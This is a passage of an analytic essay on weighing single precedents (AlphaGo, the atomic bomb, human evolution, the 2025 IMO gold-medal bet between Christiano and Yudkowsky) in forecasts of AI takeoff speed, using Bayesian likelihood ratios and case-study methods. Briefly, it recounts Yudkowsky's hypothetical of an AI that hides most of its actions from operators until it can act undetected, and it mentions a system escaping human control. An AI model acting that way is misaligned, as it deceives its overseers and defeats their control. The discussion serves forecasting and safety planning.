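The first jump is no evidence about which of the two 1% priors was right. Both forecasters gave it a 1% probability, so the likelihood ratio between their priors is 1. Only a second case from the same class would begin to distinguish them. After the first jump, the forecaster with the weak prior gives another jump a 10% chance and the other forecaster gives it 2%, so a second jump would favour the weak prior by about 5 to 1.

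The strength of a prior therefore depends on what someone believes about the class. The weak prior suits someone who thinks technologies like AI either almost never jump or jump quite often, but doesn't know which. She would learn a lot from one example. The strong prior suits someone who thinks jumps are rare accidents that happen at about the same low rate everywhere. She can accept that the atomic bomb was a huge jump and still learn almost nothing from it about the next technology.

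Doubts about relevance weaken the case further, even for the forecaster with the weak prior. Suppose the precedent has a 20% chance of sharing AI's causes, and had a 10% chance of jumping if it doesn't share them. She expected relevant cases to jump only 1% of the time, so seeing the jump lowers her probability that the case is relevant from 20% to 2.4%. Her expected rate of jumps for technologies like AI rises from 1% to only 1.2%.

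### Pooling similar cases

One way to choose a sensible prior is to look at similar cases. In *partial pooling*, a forecaster estimates what one case shows together with the rest of its group, which pulls an extreme case towards the group's average. A simple version is

estimate = group average + w × (the case − group average)

Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to *v* ÷ (*v* + *e*), where *v* is the variance of the true values across cases and *e* is the variance of the error in measuring one case. Variance is the square of the standard deviation.

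On the steepest reading of Claude Mythos Preview's score, Anthropic's models went from gaining 15.7 points a year to gaining 67.4. If the true pace between releases usually varies with a standard deviation of 8 points a year, and a pace measured over only two months has an error of 16, then *w* is 64 ÷ (64 + 256) = 0.2, and the estimated pace is about 26 points a year. If the true pace varied as much as the error, *w* would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 42. Over the next five months the models gained about 12 points a year, so even the estimate of 26 was too high.

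Pooling also helps when someone proposes a narrower reference class. One of Sempere's readers, a member of AI Impacts, suggested treating AI as a broad category of technology, like robotics, rather than a narrow one, like condoms. Sempere divided his list this way and found that 24% of the technologies in each group had a big discontinuity. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common among the broad technologies (29%) than the narrow ones (10%).

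An estimate of 29% for medium-sized jumps in AI may be too high. It comes from 6 of 21 broad technologies, compared with 3 of 29 narrow ones, and chance could explain much of the gap. The rate for the whole list is 18%. If a forecaster adds 20 hypothetical technologies with that average rate to each group, her estimates become 23% for broad technologies and 13% for narrow ones. She could justify the number 20 if she had many such groups and could see how much their rates really varied. With two groups, it is mostly a guess, and there is no group of past AI takeoffs to learn from.

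### Cases that share a cause or a storyteller

A second case adds much less evidence if it probably shares a cause with the first. Suppose two relevant, randomly chosen jumps each have a likelihood ratio of 10, with a probability of 30% under the jumpy hypothesis and 3% under the smooth one. If they are independent given either hypothesis, their combined ratio is 100. But if there is a 50% chance that whatever caused the first jump also caused the second, the second jump has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% under the jumpy hypothesis and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 51.5% under the smooth one. Its own ratio is then only about 1.3, and the combined ratio is about 13.

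Several of AI Impacts' jumps may be linked in this way. The *Great Eastern*, one of the ten large jumps, laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which was another. Grace doubts that one jump caused the other, because an earlier cable had briefly worked without the ship. But she wonders whether the time and place were unusually good for lone enthusiasts to carry out ambitious projects. Both cables also depended on Cyrus West Field, who seems to have led all five attempts to lay one.

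A single event can also appear as several data points. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in two measures, the speed of carrying passengers and the speed of carrying weapons. Multiplying the ratios for such measures counts the same evidence twice. AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GPT-3 are separate events, but all three used deep learning.

Historically independent cases can provide much less evidence when one person selects them. Suppose a speaker lists six technologies that jumped. If he had drawn each at random, their likelihood ratios of 10 would multiply to a million. But suppose he knows the history of 200 technologies and would list six jumps whenever he could find them. He would almost certainly find six if the jumpy hypothesis were true, and would have a 56% chance of finding six even if jumps were rare. The six cases together then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

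A second speaker with a different list does not help much if both have read the same books and blog posts.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

With a forecast, people can choose the case and state their probabilities before anyone knows the result. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this once, when they disagreed about whether, by 2025, an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students.

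*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would achieve gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%, after roughly doubling a public forecast on Metaculus. Neither had studied the question for long. Christiano first gave gold 4%, but raised this after looking at past problems and finding that four correct answers out of six were sometimes enough.

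The exact deadline mattered. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the bet as one on a win before 2025, which would have excluded the decisive contest. Yudkowsky had also spoken of the capability existing by the *end* of 2025. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until December.

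He also said that he would give no partial credit, and that a company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems or make a hundred full attempts and report whichever one won gold. The last rule dealt with the search problem in advance. If each attempt had a 1% chance of gold, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad (IMO), exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). IMO graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that its model had worked under the same rules as the students, with no tools or internet access. Both systems solved the first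 five problems and failed on the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The prediction market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is easy to calculate:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

Christiano had described this in advance as one *bit* of credit for Yudkowsky, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain more than Christiano because he had given the higher probability to something both men thought unlikely. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would have increased both his possible gain and his possible loss. At 30%, the ratio would have been 3.75 in Yudkowsky's favour if an AI won gold and about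 1.3 in Christiano's favour if none did.

So someone who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano first suggested this himself, but withdrew it as general advice because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable than 2. When two people have each spent a few hours on a problem, the outcome of their bet depends on the work they did in those hours as well as on their views of the world.

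Nobody could have picked this question for its outcome, so it is much better evidence than a remembered precedent. But Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, and Christiano pointed out that this made it likely to contain an unusual mistake. Christiano thought he had overestimated how hard the problems were, as people often do in fields they know well.

### From mathematics to takeoff speed

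Before the contest, Christiano gave a surprisingly large estimate of how much the result should change his view of takeoff. He thought a win for Yudkowsky might move him from a 30% chance of a hard (that is, fast) takeoff to 50%, or somewhat less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. Going from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. To be consistent with his 8% forecast, he must have given gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be fast and a 6% chance if it wasn't.

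In the same post, however, he gave reasons to think the bet was weak evidence about the deeper disagreement. AI performance at the IMO had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so even a sudden success would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

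The details of the result are further reason for a smaller update. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some results might generate hype without telling us anything new. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this had happened. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated that year's easiest problem 5 and its hardest 50. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25. Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems that easy.

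AI systems had already solved harder problems. In 2024, Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved one rated 40 for difficulty, and in May 2025 Google announced that a language model had solved one rated 30 from an American contest. Epoch AI saw the gold medals mainly as progress in reliability, because the models had one chance to submit each proof and made no errors in the five they solved.

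Google's 2024 entry had also been a clear precursor. It scored 28 points, enough for silver, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. A year later the score was 35. This is close to the gradual pattern Christiano expects. By his own account, even before the 2025 contest, public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. That is good evidence that he had underestimated the pace, but progress can be fast without a sudden jump.

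*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* goes further and argues that the result was on trend. If models could complete 20-minute tasks and that length doubled three times, they could complete 160-minute tasks, which is longer than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem. A reader objected that it is suspicious to call the result predictable when nobody had predicted it. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to people who call the result a jump without having said beforehand where the trend would lead.

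We can put rough numbers on how much evidence is lost on the way from mathematics to takeoff. Suppose takeoff speed affects the chance of gold only through whether AI mathematics is advancing unusually fast. Say this has a 60% chance if takeoff will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be slow. Let gold have a 16% chance if mathematics is advancing unusually fast and an 8% chance otherwise:

1. If takeoff will be fast, the chance of gold is 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 8% = 12.8%.
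2. If takeoff will be slow, it is 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 8% = 11.2%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 12.8 ÷ 11.2, or about 1.14.

Someone who began with a 30% chance of a fast takeoff would move to 33%, not to Christiano's 50%. A tighter link between mathematics and takeoff would raise the ratio, but under these assumptions it could not exceed 2. Christiano's larger figure deserves some weight because he committed to it before the result. But the hardest problem went unsolved, and he had said he would update less in that case.

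Yudkowsky and Christiano would need many more bets like this to settle much. Five independent wins at 2 to 1 would give a combined ratio of 32 to 1. But if all five bets were about mathematics tests that AI passed because of the same new training method, they would together count for little more than one.

### A procedure

A forecaster can work through any precedent in five steps. Here they are for AlphaGo, again with illustrative figures:

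1. **State how the case was found.** People began citing AlphaGo after it had succeeded. Suppose they would have cited a similar jump in any of ten areas of AI, including chess, poker and image recognition.
2. **Name the rivals.** Large jumps occur in 30% of trends that share the causes of AI takeoff, or in 3% of them.
3. **Give both probabilities.** If all ten areas share those causes, the chance of at least one jump is 97% under the first hypothesis and 26% under the second. The ratio is 3.7.
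4. **Discount for relevance.** AlphaGo is itself an AI system, but mastering a board game may have little in common with takeoff. Suppose each area has a 50% chance of sharing the relevant causes, and otherwise a 10% chance of jumping anyway. The chance of at least one jump is then 89% under the first hypothesis and 49% under the second, which lowers the ratio to 1.8.
5. **Vary the prior.** The table starts from three different probabilities for the jumpy hypothesis. The last two columns give the chance that AI takeoff itself includes a large jump, if it is a typical member of the class.

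| Jumpy hypothesis, before | Jumpy hypothesis, after | Jump in AI takeoff, before | Jump in AI takeoff, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 31% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 65% | 16.5% | 20.4% |

The starting belief matters more here than AlphaGo does. Someone who thinks the case is much more relevant can raise that probability from 50% to 90%, which increases the ratio to 3.1. In the middle row, the chance of a jump in AI takeoff would then rise from 8.4% to 14.7%.

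## When one case can carry an argument

A single case can be weak evidence for one claim and still settle another. Given the figures above, AlphaGo barely changes a forecast of AI takeoff. But scientists sometimes give up a theory after one observation, and political scientists have spent decades working out what they can learn from one war or one revolution.

### Counterexamples

One exception is enough to refute the claim that technology never jumps, and the atomic bomb is such an exception. Its explosive power per kilogram was thousands of years ahead of trend. But the bomb doesn't show how often technologies jump, because it would refute the claim whether one technology in two jumped or one in ten thousand.

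Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, applies the same logic to claims that one thing is sufficient for another. For example, some scholars hold that two democracies never go to war with each other. A single such war would badly damage the theory, so researchers have looked closely at the borderline cases and mostly concluded that one of the countries was not a democracy or that the fighting was not a war. They may be right every time, but Levy warns that people can use this kind of inquiry to protect a theory they like. Gradualists face the same temptation when they say that the bomb was not a jump in cost, or that Go had little funding.

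Yudkowsky also offers counterexamples to Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI will have changed the world before an incredibly powerful one arrives. In their exchange, he imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators but does nothing suspicious because it expects them to catch it. An AI that can hide everything acts at once, though it may arrive only hours later and use nearly the same technology.

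Yudkowsky stresses that he is not forecasting this particular story. He uses it to show that similar technology does not guarantee similar effects, and for that it only has to be possible. But Christiano claims only that gradual effects are *probable*, so the story does little to weaken his claim unless it is likely.

### Crucial cases

In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that some cases test a theory much better than others. If a theory succeeds where it seemed least likely to, it will probably succeed elsewhere too. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York: if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere. A theory that fails where it seemed most likely to succeed is in serious doubt. We learn little when a theory succeeds or fails as expected.

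Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. If governments ever act like a single rational person, they should do so when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Allison found that even then, bureaucratic routines and internal politics explained much of what happened. The same finding about a budget dispute would not have been surprising.

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg rejects the common view that nobody can generalise from a single case. One of his examples is a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains. It chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than a random sample of workplaces, because if workers there had brain damage, workers in less careful places probably did too.

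He also argues that much of experts' skill comes from knowing thousands of concrete cases. That is a good reason to study cases, but it doesn't help someone who has only one. Other political scientists were more cautious than Eckstein. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* reports that Arend Lijphart thought one case should not necessarily decide whether to accept or reject a theory.

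The clinic could choose a crucial case because it already knew which workplaces were safer. To do the same for takeoff, people would have to agree on where jumps are least likely. Christiano's theory suggests they are least likely in a crowded, well-funded field, so a ten-year jump there would be strong evidence against it. By his account, Go was too thinly funded to count. Language models in 2026 are a much better test, and Claude Mythos Preview was only about five months ahead of its trend.

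Levy adds that a single case is a good test only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and the researcher says beforehand what evidence would count against it. Researchers also cannot test a theory on the same facts they used to construct it. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution to develop his view of takeoff, so that case cannot also be an independent test of his view. AlphaGo Zero is a fairer test in this respect because it came nine years after his debate with Hanson, but neither man had said what he expected to happen in Go.

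### Hoops and smoking guns

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, classifies tests of a theory by how firmly the theory makes a prediction and whether rival theories make it too.

| Test | Example | If the theory passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Was the suspect in the state on the day of the murder? | Little support | Refuted |
| Smoking gun | Did anyone see the suspect holding a smoking gun? | Strong support | Little damage |
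| Doubly decisive | Does the bank's film show the suspect robbing it? | Strong support | Refuted |
| Straw in the wind | Did Hitler leave a written order for the Holocaust? | Slight support | Slight damage |

A theory must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing doesn't establish it. Passing a smoking-gun test does establish a theory, though a theory can fail one and still be true. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, no written order from Hitler for the Holocaust survives, yet historians agree that he ordered it.

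People can disagree about which kind of test a piece of evidence provides. In December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II held a warlike meeting with his military leaders. Some historians treat it as a smoking gun for a German plot to start a major war. Others answer that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean, so he might have talked that way without any plot.

AlphaGo Zero and human evolution each amount to different tests of different claims:

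| Case | Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Superhuman Go requires learning from human games | Hoop | Fails |
| AlphaGo Zero | Simple learning systems can replace accumulated human knowledge in most fields | Hoop | Passes |
| AlphaGo Zero | AI takeoff will be fast | Straw in the wind | Passes |
| Human evolution | Modifying an ape's brain can lead to an enormous gain in power | Smoking gun | Passes |
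| Human evolution | AI takeoff will be fast | Straw in the wind | Passes |

Go has exact rules, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. If simple learning systems could not succeed at Go without human knowledge, even after a serious effort, they would be very unlikely to succeed without it in medicine or business. However, they could succeed at Go and still fail in both of those fields.

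Human evolution is a smoking gun for the claim about apes' brains because the gain happened. If it had never happened on Earth, that would not have refuted the claim, because the gain might still have been possible. For takeoff speed, human evolution and AlphaGo Zero are only straws in the wind, because gradualists explain both differently. Christiano attributes the human leap to what evolution was selecting for, and Hanson regards AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool.

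### Evidence in decibels

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop Van Evera's categories altogether, because evidence differs only in degree. They measure it in decibels, like sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. People can add the decibels for separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying their ratios, as long as they allow for any overlap between the pieces.

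Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence of about 30 decibels, the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a normal conversation, as decisive. By this standard, some evidence called a "smoking gun" is rather weak. The political scientist Andrew Bennett had illustrated the term with evidence that had a 20% probability if a theory was true and a 5% probability if it was false, which is only 6 decibels. Bennett later welcomed Fairfield and Charman's approach, writing in *A Seminal Achievement* (2022) that their book clarifies the logic even for people who prefer not to use numbers. AlphaGo's illustrative ratio of 1.8 comes to 2.6 decibels, slightly less than the smallest change in loudness that people notice, which is about 3.

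They also insist on comparing a theory with specific rivals rather than with its negation. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove to frame A.

People have different reasons for believing that takeoff will not be fast, so a precedent can count more against some of them than others. AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence against someone who thinks accumulated human knowledge is indispensable than against someone who expects jumps in thinly funded fields. Human evolution counts against the view that small changes to a mind always have small effects, but hardly against Christiano's view. People should therefore say which theories they are comparing before asking how much weight a precedent deserves.

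Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary. One of the main benefits they expect is that people can find exactly where they disagree. On human evolution, for example, Yudkowsky and Christiano might agree that the leap was real and disagree only about how probable Christiano's theory made it.

### Mechanisms and abstractions

Someone who understands why a case turned out as it did may not need many similar cases. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in November 2008. Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* had offered a precedent older than human evolution, the first molecule that could copy itself. He argued that everything alive descends from it because nothing else on the planet was searching for better designs. Hanson accepted this history but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to make a forecast from it.

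Hanson wrote in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that every comparison ignores some details and keeps others, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. We need a hammer's length and the weight of its head to calculate how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A hammer may therefore resemble a mask as a decoration but not as part of a tool kit. For the growth of machine minds, Hanson trusted the abstractions that economists use to study innovation. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to AI by those abstractions.

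Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that putting these events in one category nearly settles the argument in advance. He described two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can observe that other people who drank it died, or we can work out what the poison does to nerves and muscles, which works even if nobody has ever drunk it.

Hanson answered that his list of events was not arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had tested the economists' abstractions over decades. One reader added that Yudkowsky's central concept, the "optimization process", was also very broad.

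The history of physics supports Yudkowsky's point about mechanisms. Before the first nuclear reactor ran, Enrico Fermi calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. He had no earlier reactor to compare it with, but he had many measurements of neutrons and uranium, just as the prediction about hemlock depends on many experiments with other molecules. An argument from mechanism can work with few cases of the whole event only because it draws on many observations of the parts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a calculation like Fermi's.

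### Fitting a mechanism afterwards

When nobody has measured a mechanism, its defenders can usually make it fit the evidence. In June 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that history speeds up when an invention improves the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. Hanson inferred that, if so, growth should have increased most with natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Other speed-ups should have been much smaller.

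The predictions did poorly. Hanson estimated that farming and industry each increased growth about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers, so writing probably didn't cause farming.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his idea and that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought of major innovations. He then explained how farming could fit his idea. It supported a hundred times as many people, their surplus food supported cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. He also doubted that growth was the right measure, because a new kind of wolf that hunts better but needs more food may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall.

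Both answers are reasonable, but together they make it hard for any record of growth to count against the theory. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that the next such invention would cause a speed-up if earlier ones had not coincided with past speed-ups.

One remedy is to test the mechanism on a part of the case that nobody used to construct it. Levy recounts how the psychologist Donald Campbell once dismissed single-case studies because they offered many possible causes and only one outcome. Campbell withdrew the criticism after realising that a theory about one culture also predicts dozens of other features of that culture, each of which a researcher can check.

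DeepMind's experiments on AlphaGo Zero's design are unusually good evidence about why it was strong, much better than a comparison with other famous inventions could be. Nobody can run similar experiments on human evolution, such as repeating it with a smaller brain or without language.

### Using history to rule out a curve

By 2013 Yudkowsky had proposed a more careful use for history. Each side should write down how much improvement an AI gets from a given amount of work on itself, then say which of these curves the past rules out. One pessimistic curve says that *w* units of work bring a gain of only log(w). If the AI reinvests each gain, its successive results are

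log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), …

With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing, so self-improvement levels off.

Yudkowsky argues that human evolution counts against such steeply diminishing returns. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about two million years. If each equal gain in intelligence required ten times as much evolution as the one before, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about 20 million years, but it also took roughly two million.

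This argument is much better than saying that AI will leap because humans did. It uses one case to rule out only one kind of curve. It still assumes that the two gains were about equal, though nobody has a scale for measuring them, and that engineers face a curve like evolution's.

We can learn about the engineers' curve by studying AI research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this research as subject to two opposing forces. Better AI systems speed it up, while the remaining improvements to software get harder to find. We would learn far more about takeoff from good measurements of those forces than from fossils, though the human case would still have been useful for suggesting what to measure.

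### Heavy tails

Dropping an extreme case as a fluke, as forecasters are often tempted to do, is sensible if they want to describe a typical event. It is a serious error if the quantity they are studying has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total effect.

The large jumps in AI Impacts' survey look heavy-tailed. The ten jumps add up to about 13,100 years of progress, and nuclear weapons account for 7,000 of them. The average jump is about 1,300 years with nuclear weapons and under 700 without them. The nuclear jump is also more than nine standard deviations above the average of the other nine. That would be practically impossible if the sizes followed a bell curve, so this one case is enough to discredit the curve, even if it fits the other nine well.

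A common model of a heavy tail is

chance of an event larger than x = (m ÷ x)^α

where *m* is the smallest possible size and *α* controls how quickly large events become rare. If *α* is 3, the largest 1% of events account for about 5% of the total effect. If *α* is 1.2, they account for 46%. The true average is then six times the smallest size. But a random sample of 50 events has a 60% chance of missing the largest 1% entirely, and samples that do miss them average only about 3.2 times the smallest size. Someone could study 50 technologies accurately and still badly underestimate the average jump.

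Arguments from long lists of gradual technologies are weak because the lists can't show how far an exception might depart from the pattern. Similarly, Epoch AI's compute trend without AlphaGo can't show how far ahead of the others a single project might get.

Even where progress has a heavy tail, however, not every striking case is important. We can't estimate *α* from the atomic bomb alone, or use it to determine whether progress in AI has a heavy tail. The bomb's jump equaled 7,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate, but that is weak evidence about the size of a jump in AI, where trends move far faster.

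### Belief and planning

A case can deserve little weight in someone's beliefs and still change what she should do. In the illustrative calculation for AlphaGo, the chance that AI takeoff includes a large jump rose from 8.4% to 11.5%. Suppose that preparing for such a jump costs 30 units and would prevent 300 units of loss if the jump happened:

expected saving = chance of a jump × loss prevented

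Before she considers AlphaGo, the expected saving is about 25 units, which is too little to make preparing worthwhile. Afterwards it is about 35, so preparing is worthwhile. The break-even probability is 10%, and weak evidence was enough to raise her estimate above it.

Now suppose preparing would prevent 3,000 units of loss, which lowers the break-even point to 1%. Even the most sceptical forecaster in that calculation, who started at 4.4%, should have been preparing before she heard of AlphaGo. The possible loss is large enough to justify preparing on its own, so the precedent doesn't change her decision. People who say AlphaGo persuaded them to prepare may have been persuaded by the size of the possible loss.

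Planners can also use a case to look for gaps in their plans. For example, an AI company could ask whether its safety tests would detect a rise in capability as fast as AlphaGo Zero's while the model was still training. The question is useful even if such rises are rare, provided that asking it takes little effort.

One objection is that anyone with a vivid story could demand precautions in the same way. But if the story has only a one in a million chance of coming true, preventing a loss of 300 units is worth 0.0003 units, and spending 30 on it would be foolish. The storyteller could make the precaution look worthwhile by raising the loss to 300 million units, but larger disasters are usually less likely. On the heavy-tailed curve with *α* at 1.2, a loss ten times as large is about 16 times as rare, so the expected loss falls.

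Vivid stories can also support opposite precautions. If a rival country might turn a six-month lead in AI into overwhelming military power, it seems prudent to hurry. If an untested system might escape human control, it seems prudent to slow down. Both stories concern a fast takeoff. Since caution could justify either response, choosing between them requires estimating how likely each danger is and how much each response would change it.

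Such estimates will be rough, but a planner may not need a precise one. In the first example, she only has to decide whether the chance of a jump is above or below 10%. If she is confident it is 2% or 40%, an argument about AlphaGo is unlikely to change the plan.
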